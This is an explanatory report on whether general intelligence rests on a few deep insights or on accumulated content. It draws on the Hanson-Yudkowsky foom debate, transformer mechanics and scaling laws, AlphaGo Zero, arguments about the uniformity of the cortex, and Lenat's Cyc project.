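# What transformer scaling and uneven AI capabilities say about whether intelligence rests on a few insights

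## The question and the terms it uses

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure tunes on examples. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), at first for translating text. Large transformers now write prose and software, interpret images and solve mathematical problems, tasks for which AI researchers used to build separate kinds of system. That success could mean that general intelligence rests on a few deep ideas, and that the transformer and its training already contain some or all of them. It could also mean that intelligence is mostly accumulated knowledge plus many small improvements, and that the transformer is a convenient container for them. The dispute is over how many deep ideas general intelligence needs, and how much each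 contributes.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, before the transformer existed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their live debate in 2011 ("foom" was their shorthand for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly). Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. Hanson asked how powerful architecture is in AI, how many architectural insights people can find, and how quickly they can find them. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together increase it about a million times. He thought even this would fall well short of what one project would need to leave all the others behind.

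The answer determines what a forecaster should watch. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described the case that worried Yudkowsky. If many powerful insights about thinking remain undiscovered, a team that finds one could build an AI that is better at finding the next, and could pull ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. Trends in spending or data would give little warning of such a jump. If broad competence comes from knowledge and computing power, progress depends on things that many groups have and that outsiders can roughly measure. If the necessary ideas are already known, forecasting AI is largely a matter of forecasting how much computing power and data developers can buy.

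### Three things that "architecture" can mean

Hanson used "content" for a system's small, modular features and "architecture" for its most important and least modular ones. In his sense, an architecture is the general design of a mind. Machine-learning researchers use the word more narrowly, for the plan of a network's computations, which is fixed before training begins. The claim that one architecture now does everything is therefore ambiguous.

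The *network design* specifies which numbers the program multiplies and adds, and in what order. The *training method* is the rule that sets the parameters. Current language models are first trained to predict the next item in a sequence, then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The *recipe* is everything else a developer has to get right, such as which data to collect, how to filter, mix and order them, and how to keep a long training run stable.

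How simple a language model looks depends on whether one counts only the network design and basic training method or the whole recipe. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) fits a complete GPT-style model, with the procedures for training it and generating text, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. This is good evidence that the design and basic training method are small, but it is no evidence about the recipe. The pseudocode leaves out the data and the "tricks" listed at the end of the paper, such as cleaned data, better optimisers, schedules for the size of each training step and careful starting values.

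The recipe is also the hardest part for outsiders to inspect. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial developers often leave the data recipe and architectural details out of their technical reports. It treats which data and training steps matter most as an open question.

In this report, an *insight* is a general idea about building thinking or learning systems that improves performance across many tasks. Knowledge about one task does not count, so a better filter for medical text is not an insight.

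### How a transformer works

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Phuong and Hutter's example, "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", has 36 characters but only seven words. Using single characters as tokens would make sequences very long, and using whole words would require an enormous vocabulary that still failed on new words, so practical systems use fragments such as "ing" and "pre". A table then assigns each token an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts (512 numbers in the 2017 model). The program adds a second list that encodes the token's position, because the network could not otherwise distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

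**Attention.** This is the step in which each token's list of numbers takes in information from other tokens. The program multiplies every token's list by three learned matrices and so obtains three new lists, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of each key, the whole operation is

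softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tokens are "The", "cat" and "slept", and the query for "slept" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
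| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The third column holds the dot products: multiply the matching entries and add them up, so that "cat" gets 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, here 11.11, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output for "slept" is the weighted average of the values:

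0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10) = (3.3, 9.1)

Most of that comes from "cat". Training fixes the three matrices, but the program computes new weights for every sentence, so the same network can link a verb to its subject in one place and a pronoun to its noun in another. A model that generates text must not use later tokens, so it sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. "The" can then draw only on itself, and "cat" only on "The" and itself. Real models run several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight in each attention layer.

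**The feed-forward network and the stack.** After attention, each token's list passes separately through a small two-step network, called the feed-forward network. In the 2017 version, the first step expands 512 numbers to 2,048 and sets the negative ones to zero, and the second shrinks them back to 512. After both attention and the feed-forward network, the program adds the output to the input and rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. Attention and the feed-forward network together make one layer, and a transformer is a stack of these layers. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Most current language models keep only the writing half and use many more layers.

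After the last layer, a matrix turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The **training loss** is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training software averages the loss over many tokens, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the average, and shifts every parameter slightly that way. It repeats this a very large number of times.

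The transformer can be counted as a single insight or as a combination of four or five. Attention already existed in translation systems, where researchers had added it to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token after another. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence so that hardware could process all positions of a training text in parallel. They took two other parts from earlier work, the addition of a step's input to its output and the rescaling of intermediate values. Someone who counts only ideas that changed what was possible will reach a smaller number than someone who counts every general idea that helped.

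### Training, and what it costs

The first and longest phase is *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. SmolLM3, an openly documented model that van Duijn and colleagues describe, was pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code, in three stages that mixed these sources in different proportions. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

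In *post-training*, the next stage, developers fine-tune the base model on example questions with good answers. They then usually adjust it to human preferences, often by training a second model to predict which of two answers people would favour and using its scores as rewards.

In mathematics and code, a computer can judge the model's answers. *Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* has the model produce several answers to a problem and uses a program to test each one, for example by running the code or checking the sum. Training then makes the answers that did better than the others more likely. The model no longer imitates text that someone wrote, as it does in pretraining, and this matters for the dispute over content, although people still have to supply the problems and the checks. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether pretraining provides most of the knowledge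 and post-training only shapes how the model presents it.

*Training computation* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate about six operations per parameter per token, with two to compute the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about five times what Vaswani and colleagues estimated for their larger translation model.

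### Scaling laws and benchmarks

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the quantity that grows, L∞ is the lower limit that L approaches as C increases, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Plotting L − L∞ against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α.

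Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found exponents of about 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for computation. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only 0.95. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much computation. The trend was still regular over eight orders of magnitude in computation. With the number of parameters held fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

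*From Approximation to Emergence* treats such a formula as a local empirical model rather than a law of nature, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Advice based on the formula can also be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a growing budget should go mostly into larger models and only a little into more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found, from more than 400 trained models, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget by training on four times the data.

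A scaling law predicts loss, which is only the average error in guessing tokens. To find out what a model can do, researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher, also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score was 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher's. If the test items were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory, which bears directly on the question of content. Benchmark developers often keep part of the test private for this reason.

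### Three views, and a separate question about speed

The *few-insights view*, which Yudkowsky defended in 2008, is that general intelligence rests on a small number of deep, general ideas. In its *missing-insight version*, today's systems still lack at least one of them. The *scaling view* is that the ideas are few but we already have them, so only more computing power and data are needed. The *content view*, which was Hanson's, is that broad competence comes mainly from large amounts of content and computing power and many small improvements.

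None of these is a claim about speed, although the 2008 debate often confused the two. Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to rise sharply within weeks or hours, and Hanson objected that anyone who relies on future insights must ask how often they occur as well as how many the field needs. Yudkowsky rightly replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them in reasonable time, and should be asked first. A field might need three ideas and wait thirty years for each, or need ten thousand small improvements and make them all in five years because enough people and machines are working on them. A single idea can also yield slow, regular gains for as long as budgets grow, as the scaling laws show for loss, so smooth progress is not by itself evidence against a small number of insights.

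## The case that intelligence rests on a few deep ideas

The few-insights view starts from human evolution. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet they can prove theorems and design rockets. Chimpanzees, close relatives of humans, do neither. If a short stretch of evolution made that difference, the change behind it was probably small. It must also have been general, because evolution did not select for the ability to prove theorems or design rockets.

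### Yudkowsky's reasons

After their live debate in 2011, Hanson listed on Overcoming Bias six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. He answered each one. His list gives only Yudkowsky's observations, so the middle column of this table adds the inference from each one.

| Observation | How it would support the view | Hanson's answer |
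|---|---|---|
| People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others (the common IQ factor) | One feature of the brain may lift many abilities at once | Mating between similar people, tasks that help one another, or some general resource in brain chemistry could produce the same pattern |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning | A better design could avoid them | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real choices |
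| Humans dominate chimpanzees | A small change in the brain had a huge effect | Humans accumulated insights through culture, helped by language and free hands |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | They lack some component that practice cannot supply | People with low IQs cannot do top-level work either, and nobody thinks their brains have a different architecture |
| People invented "science", and many fields then advanced | One general method can serve many subjects | Science needed enough people in communication, and no change to the brain |
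| Researchers who aim at general AI work on architectures and share little content | Those closest to the problem bet on design | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

This is an opponent's summary, and it gives the six reasons equal weight, whereas Yudkowsky put most weight on the comparison with chimpanzees. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalled telling Hanson that humans had "an architectural improvement over chimpanzees that counted for a lot", and stressing both that jump in generality and the power of an AI to improve itself. His short comments in the debate volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky fit this recollection. He thought farming set "too low a standard" to be listed with human brains among great innovations. He also asked why human brains took over the world when the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built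 tools for building better tools in the 1960s, did not. He answered that some improvements feed much more directly into the next, which is a claim about speed as much as about the number of ideas.

The IQ argument is weaker than it looks because everyone who takes an IQ test has a human brain, so the scores show only what varies within one design. A feature that all test-takers share would not show up in the correlations, even if it made them all intelligent. The argument from science is stronger, because the experimental method is a general idea about how to think and it helped both chemists and geologists. Hanson's answer explains why science appeared when it did, but not why one method suited so many subjects.

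The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to judge. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 post, Peter McCluskey cited evidence from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* that three-year-old humans score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and do better only at social learning. McCluskey asked why a large improvement in general intelligence should be so hard to see at that age. Part of the answer may be that humans mature more slowly. But if Henrich is right that the human advantage is a better way of learning from others, that would still be a general idea about how to build a learning system, and so an insight in the sense used here, although it helps only once there is a culture to learn from.

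### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The earlier AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge who was winning, and it had learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both jobs and learned without handcrafted features or human games. After three days of playing against itself it was superhuman, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet.

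Given a position, the network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure then tries out continuations of those moves and rates the moves better than the network did. The program plays a game against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its initial move ratings are closer to the search's and its estimates of the winner are closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Over about five million games, the program on its own developed skills that had taken people centuries to develop.

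Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. As he understood Hanson's position, the great barriers to fast progress by any one AI project were the need for accumulated human knowledge and the need for specialised components from many companies. Go players had built up a large body of opening sequences and tactics. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better, with fewer parts than its predecessor.

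This result supports the premise that a compact learning method can produce its own content. Even if an expert's skill consists of thousands of details, a machine doesn't necessarily have to get them from people. The result is weaker evidence about how many ideas the method itself requires. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise in using "existing ideas like ResNets". AlphaGo Zero was therefore at least as much a good combination of known ideas as a new idea. The transformer also took from ResNets the technique of adding a layer's input to its output.

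Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that the program "clearly isn't a general AI". He also said that Hanson's side could still assume the real world contains many facts that humans gathered over centuries and that are very hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He considered this assumption new and rather desperate, and wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

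It is reasonable to doubt that success at Go carries over to fields such as biology and law. The rules of Go determine everything there is to know about the game, and a program can generate as many games as it has time for. One commenter pointed out that nobody can deduce facts about China from personal experience, and that most human knowledge comes from what other people say or write. The same is true of biology and law. Robin Hanson replied that success at one narrow task is weak evidence about systems that must do many.

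The method did generalize across board games. Later in 2017, DeepMind applied it to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and after a day of training it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. Another commenter roughly estimated that DeepMind's program had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish in that match, perhaps enough to explain the margin of victory. The chess result is therefore better evidence that one method can work for several games than that the method was superior.

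### An idea that nobody has found yet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered and which language models lack. He thinks developers make up for its absence with enormous computing power and laborious engineering. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, and Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar across every subject.

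Byrnes compares three expectations about a new use for AI, such as controlling an unfamiliar robot. Many economists expect people to do research and development for each new use. Researchers who think language models will become generally intelligent expect AI systems to do that work. Byrnes expects that it won't be needed. A person operating a new robot by remote control gets much better within a few hours, using the brain they already have, and he thinks one AI design could learn in the same way.

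Byrnes's evidence is the human brain, especially the cortex, its folded outer sheet. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and acquires its abilities through experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations built on them are toy models. A complete theory could be turned into a program able to do what people do. Nobody can write such a program, so Byrnes concludes that at least one important idea about learning is still missing.

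For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, he has an argument about the whole brain. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which must specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. The genome has some three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at most, while the cortex has on the order of 100 trillion connections. The genes therefore cannot list each connection and can only hold rules for growing a brain that learns. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and humans invented farming, science and computers without further changes to the brain's design.

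This argument limits how much content people are born with, but it does not limit the number of ideas to a few. The genome's 750 megabytes is tiny compared with the brain's connections, but it is far more than 50 lines of pseudocode for a transformer and has room for thousands of small evolved improvements. The first commenter on the post thought the brain seemed much more complex than a language model, and added that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models even though they had taken many years to develop.

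The human record also doesn't separate the brain's learning algorithm from what it learned. A brain needs years of care and company before it can do anything impressive. Some brilliant people had little schooling, but none grew up without other people. Byrnes points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created although no one around them used a grammatical language they could copy. This is good evidence that children can invent grammar, but it doesn't show that people could invent science in the same way, since every scientist on record began with a large inheritance of language, tools and earlier results.

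Byrnes argues that such an idea could exist even though nobody has found it. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof could still turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. These cases show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but they are no evidence that this one exists, so the argument depends heavily on the cortex.

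### Is the cortex really uniform?

Some of the evidence comes from brains that have adapted. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a man who lost the entire left half of his brain at age five but later graduated from college and has above-average intelligence. The post also notes that visual areas can take on tasks they did not evolve for, and that several general-purpose learning programs, given images or sounds, find patterns much like those in the brain's sensory areas. These findings show that cortex is flexible, but they are weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because the man's remaining hemisphere had its own version of most areas, and different algorithms can find the same patterns in the same data.

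The main neuroscientific objection is that the cortex varies systematically from place to place. *The Structural Model* (García Cabezas et al., 2019) sorts cortical areas into types by their layers. The oldest areas, which form a ring at the base of each hemisphere, either lack layer IV or have only a rudimentary one. The areas beyond them have six layers, and species differ in how many of these six-layer areas they have and how elaborate the layers are. If each layer performs a different part of the computation, an area that lacks a layer presumably computes something different.

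Recordings of electrical activity have led to a similar dispute. A 2024 study reported that a characteristic shift in the frequency of brain waves marks layer IV across many areas, and its automatic method found the pattern in 64 percent of the team's recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain wave claim*, critics who tried the method located the layer in 40 percent of recordings from one auditory area, 32 percent from another and only 8 percent from visual cortex. This counts against a universal wave pattern but matters less for Byrnes, since areas could follow the same learning rule and still produce different rhythms.

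He answers the anatomical objection by comparing differences in the layers, including a missing layer IV, to the settings of a learning program. An engineer can make a network wider or deeper without changing how it learns. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, takes the same position in the forum thread *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*. The main visual area of primates has extra layers, but other mammals see without them, so he regards them as refinements to a system whose principles all mammals share. Byrnes has since revised some of his neuroscience and added a note to *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), his early defence of the idea, warning that it contains mistakes.

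Whether this reply works depends on how much the settings contribute to what each cortical area can do. In transformers, large changes in the ratio of width to depth hardly affect the loss, but nobody has made the equivalent measurement in brains. If the cortex is similar, Byrnes can ignore most of the variation. If the variation accounts for much of what the areas can do, the cortex is closer to Hanson's picture, a common plan with many small improvements.

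The argument from the cortex is also in tension with the argument from chimpanzees. *My computational framework for the brain*, an earlier post by Byrnes, calls the neocortex (the large, evolutionarily newer part of the cortex) the home of human intelligence and adds that all mammals have one. A learning algorithm that humans share with chimpanzees and mice cannot by itself explain why humans dominate both. Something else must contribute, perhaps a larger brain, better settings or culture. A larger brain would fit the scaling view, and Hanson suggested culture, so an advocate of a few deep ideas cannot simply combine the two arguments.

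### Disagreement about what is missing

Adam Marblestone, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, also thinks that an important idea is missing, but he thinks it concerns training signals, the quantities that a system learns to raise or lower. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that the field has substantially mastered the first two but badly underexplored the third. A language model mostly learns from one signal, its training loss. Marblestone has proposed that the brain evolved many highly specific signals, which train different parts of the cortex for what an animal needs.

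Byrnes thinks the transformer is the wrong kind of algorithm, while Marblestone's view would let engineers keep much of it and change what it learns from. Marblestone's proposal also makes the few-insights view harder to separate from the content view. Using many evolved training signals is one general idea, but the signals themselves could amount to a long list of content, with each item having taken evolution a long time to get right.

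Yudkowsky's recent position is more general than either. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of the book's website called *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they describe intelligence as "a natural phenomenon, like any other" and say that scientists are still early in their attempts to understand it. This fits the missing-insight version, but it doesn't mean the explanation will be short. Biochemists understand a great deal about how a cell works, for example, and the explanation fills many volumes.

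### Whether transformers count as evidence

Byrnes thinks the success of transformers is almost no evidence about whether the missing idea exists, because he attributes their power almost entirely to imitation. People wrote down an enormous amount of what they know, and a model that learns to predict their text acquires many of their abilities. If he is right, good results in law, medicine and programming show how much knowledge the text contains.

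Language models do weaken one argument for this view, however. Before they existed, competence in so many fields seemed to require some deep general ability. If imitation can produce that breadth, then breadth is no longer evidence of such an ability, and the case has to rest on what people can do without an example to copy. Byrnes accepts this. His examples are inventions, and he compares a future brain-like AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which has to reach human level from scratch and can then keep improving.

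Others on Yudkowsky's side count transformers as evidence for it. In a comment on the AlphaGo Zero post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the argument applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, and it improved substantially when OpenAI made it bigger.

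Language models support only half of the argument Yudkowsky drew from AlphaGo Zero. He relied on both its simple design and its lack of human knowledge. Language models also have a simple design, but they depend on trillions of tokens of human writing. They support Yudkowsky's view that an architecture can be small, but also Hanson's view that a broadly competent system needs a lot of content. However, a training procedure now extracts that content from text, so a large community of specialists doesn't have to write it in by hand.

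Byrnes's version is also hard to test against language models. If their successes come from imitation and their failures come from the missing core, neither can count against it. He applies similar reasoning to the many small technical improvements behind current models. In a note added to the post in July 2026, he calls the usual account of those improvements somewhat misleading, and says that whatever truth it has comes from features of language models that brain-like AI would not share, especially their reliance on data and computing power.

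He makes one testable claim, that imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge and that it is unclear how to get far beyond it. His example in 2025 was that no AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He believes language models will never do such things, even with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but he does not argue for this in the post and allows that he could be wrong. A language model that built such a company, or regularly made important discoveries that were not in its training data, would be strong evidence against the ceiling and would remove much of the reason to think AI needs the missing idea. The idea could still exist, because a child learns to speak and reason from far less text than any language model has read.

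## The case that intelligence is mostly accumulated content

Robin Hanson compares a mind to a city. Planners could give a new city in the desert better roads, subways and pipes than New York has, but few people would move there, because New York's advantage is its many people and the many specific things they do. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, reprinted in their volume, he said that how well a mind works likewise depends mostly on how many good facts, routines and strategies it holds. He accepted that a designer can get high-level choices right or wrong, but thought these choices mattered much less than having a lot of content.

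The comparison is weak in one respect, because a new city has to attract residents away from the old one, whereas a new mind can copy what existing minds know without taking anything from them. Hanson recognized that copying would matter, and said a machine left in a basement to rediscover the world would stay far behind unless it could somehow inherit what people already know. He thought the most likely way to do this was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and run a computer model of it.

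### Small innovations and the spread of ideas

In his summary of the debate on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives five reasons to think powerful architectural insights are rare. The broadest comes from economic research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that widely useful innovations are rarer than narrow ones and usually need many small innovations to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so Hanson expects innovations that improve all of it to be very rare. In the debate volume, he applies this to Douglas Engelbart's team of toolmakers. He doubts that even traveling through time to see modern software would have helped them much, because tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

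In the interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts, 2019), Hanson says that the performance of the best locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. He says citations to research papers follow a similar pattern in every field, with the most-cited papers receiving a relatively small share of the total. Citations are a poor measure here because they count how often researchers mention a paper, not how much it improved anything. The locomotive record would also look smooth if one central idea, the steam engine, had needed generations of refinement.

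Another of the five reasons comes from economic history. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but it made their ability to do so grow faster. Hanson sees the same pattern in farming and industry, and infers that all three changes worked mainly by spreading innovations faster and further. On this view, if early humans had a better brain design, it mattered because it helped them pass on what they learned. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson grants that, in a sense, each of these revolutions probably came from a single underlying innovation. This concedes a lot to the few-insights view, though he adds that these were the three biggest innovations in human history.

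Culture is also Hanson's main answer to the comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have some culture, but Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. Modest changes could have carried humans past that threshold, and chimpanzees could not then copy humans well enough to catch up. Yudkowsky largely agreed with him about the anatomy. He said in 2011 that chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as human brains, because five million years is too short for evolution to build complex new machinery. Yudkowsky took this as evidence of how much a small change in architecture can do, while Hanson still attributed the human advantage mostly to what humans accumulated afterwards. Hanson said that if someone gave a group of people better brains and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. He told AI Impacts that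 evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

Hanson's explanation of why chimpanzees do not work as scientists is less convincing. He argued that most animals refuse to take orders from people, so chimpanzees cannot hold even the jobs they are clever enough to do. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson replied that laboratories have many roles that need little intelligence. His argument may explain why chimpanzees do not do simple laboratory work, but it does not explain why none could make a discovery.

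His answer to the argument from IQ is better, at least the part about mating between similar people. If people with good memories tend to marry people who are good at mathematics, their children will often inherit both strengths. Scores on the two kinds of test will then correlate even if the abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

### Old methods and simple tools

Two more of Hanson's reasons concern AI research. He reported that older researchers commonly see new architectural concepts as rearrangements of old ones. The transformer fits this description, since most of its parts existed before 2017, but a new arrangement of old parts can still be a general idea that improves performance across many tasks. He also observed that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. The recent successes he had in mind in 2011, such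 as Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, combined many small contributions. Watson supports the content view, but the hardware observation supports it less clearly, because the scaling view also predicts that old methods will improve with more computing power.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this position. Hanson replied in 2017 that computer science had long produced simple, general tools with superhuman performance. Sorting programs order lists far better than people can. Linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, beats human judgement at many tasks and relies on another general tool, matrix inversion. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more to follow. The earlier tools together had not come close to general intelligence, and he doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed.

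Programmers, he argued, already have many simple and powerful tools but still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. Managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. Architecture can therefore matter a great deal within one tool but much less in a broad system. In the 2019 interview, he used insects as an example. Their intelligence is largely the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings, and he thought engineers could not yet reproduce all of it.

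One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had done the opposite and replaced a complicated combination with one simple tool. Hanson replied that it was still only one more tool. That is a fair comment on a single program, but if simple tools keep replacing complicated combinations, counting tools will miss the trend. Another reader, who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky, said that years of data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would push them toward Yudkowsky's view.

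### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson's remaining reason was a lesson that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat drew from his own programs. In the 1970s, Lenat wrote AM, which used a fixed set of rules of thumb to look for new mathematical concepts. It made promising discoveries and then stalled. His next program, Eurisko, could revise its rules of thumb and won wargame tournaments with unconventional tactics, but it met similar limits. Yudkowsky greatly admired Eurisko and thought it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that guides a search. Lenat concluded that it lacked ordinary knowledge. He thought that a system can learn faster the more it knows, and that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little.

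Lenat began a project called Cyc in 1984 to supply that knowledge. His team wrote common-sense facts and rules into a database by hand, in a formal language. Once the database held enough knowledge, the system was supposed to learn on its own by reading and asking questions. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck in AI and described the program code as scaffolding for that content. Hanson and Yudkowsky reproduce the passage in the debate volume.

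Even this project, which was devoted to content, depended on general rules to keep the content manageable. A program might need to know that Mickey Mouse is not Bullwinkle the Moose. Stating every such difference separately for a billion named people and animals could take 10¹⁸ statements. With about 10,000 rules of biological classification, and one more rule that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other, the program can infer these differences.

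Lenat (1995) also explained that everyday assertions hold only by default and that some are wrong in contexts such as heart surgery, so Cyc had to treat each one as true only under certain assumptions. He still believed Cyc was nearing the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and had very high hopes for the next ten years.

Sixteen years later, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc had a lot of content and "still doesn't learn fast". He suggested that it might not have enough yet, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Any of these could be true, but a defender could say the same about every content project that failed. Cyc is the hardest case for the content view because the people who believed most firmly in content spent about 40 years collecting it, and Cyc never became the general learner Lenat had hoped for.

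Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc in 2008 as almost entirely "fake knowledge". His test was to replace all the English names in a system with random symbols and see what it could still do. IBM's chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would keep perhaps only some counting and simple logic. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person spoke or heard with a random symbol would ruin that person's conversation too. Language models suggest that arbitrary symbols were not Cyc's problem. A transformer also starts with arbitrary numbers for its tokens, but it learns how they relate from an enormous number of examples of their use, while Cyc had only the relations its staff wrote down.

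Hanson had also expected AI systems to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but they used human writing first.

### Does learned content count?

Language models can be read as supporting either man, but on the reading that favours Hanson, pretraining supplies the inheritance he said machines would need. A transformer's architecture is complete before training begins, but the model can do nothing useful until it is trained, and after trillions of tokens of human writing it can write software. Hanson's defenders add that he asked for a large base of knowledge, routines and strategies, and never said that people would have to discover a long list of algorithms one by one. If so, it doesn't matter whether people type the content in or a program extracts it from text. Lenat's principle also seems to have held up better than his project, since a trained language model can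 often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which an untrained model cannot do.

This defence leaves out part of what Hanson said. In the 2011 debate he also claimed that a human head contains millions of algorithms, and suggested that computers were slowly acquiring more kinds of them. His later remarks about tools have the same emphasis. A language model may well contain a great many algorithms, but a single training procedure produced them from text, so the model's developers did not write them.

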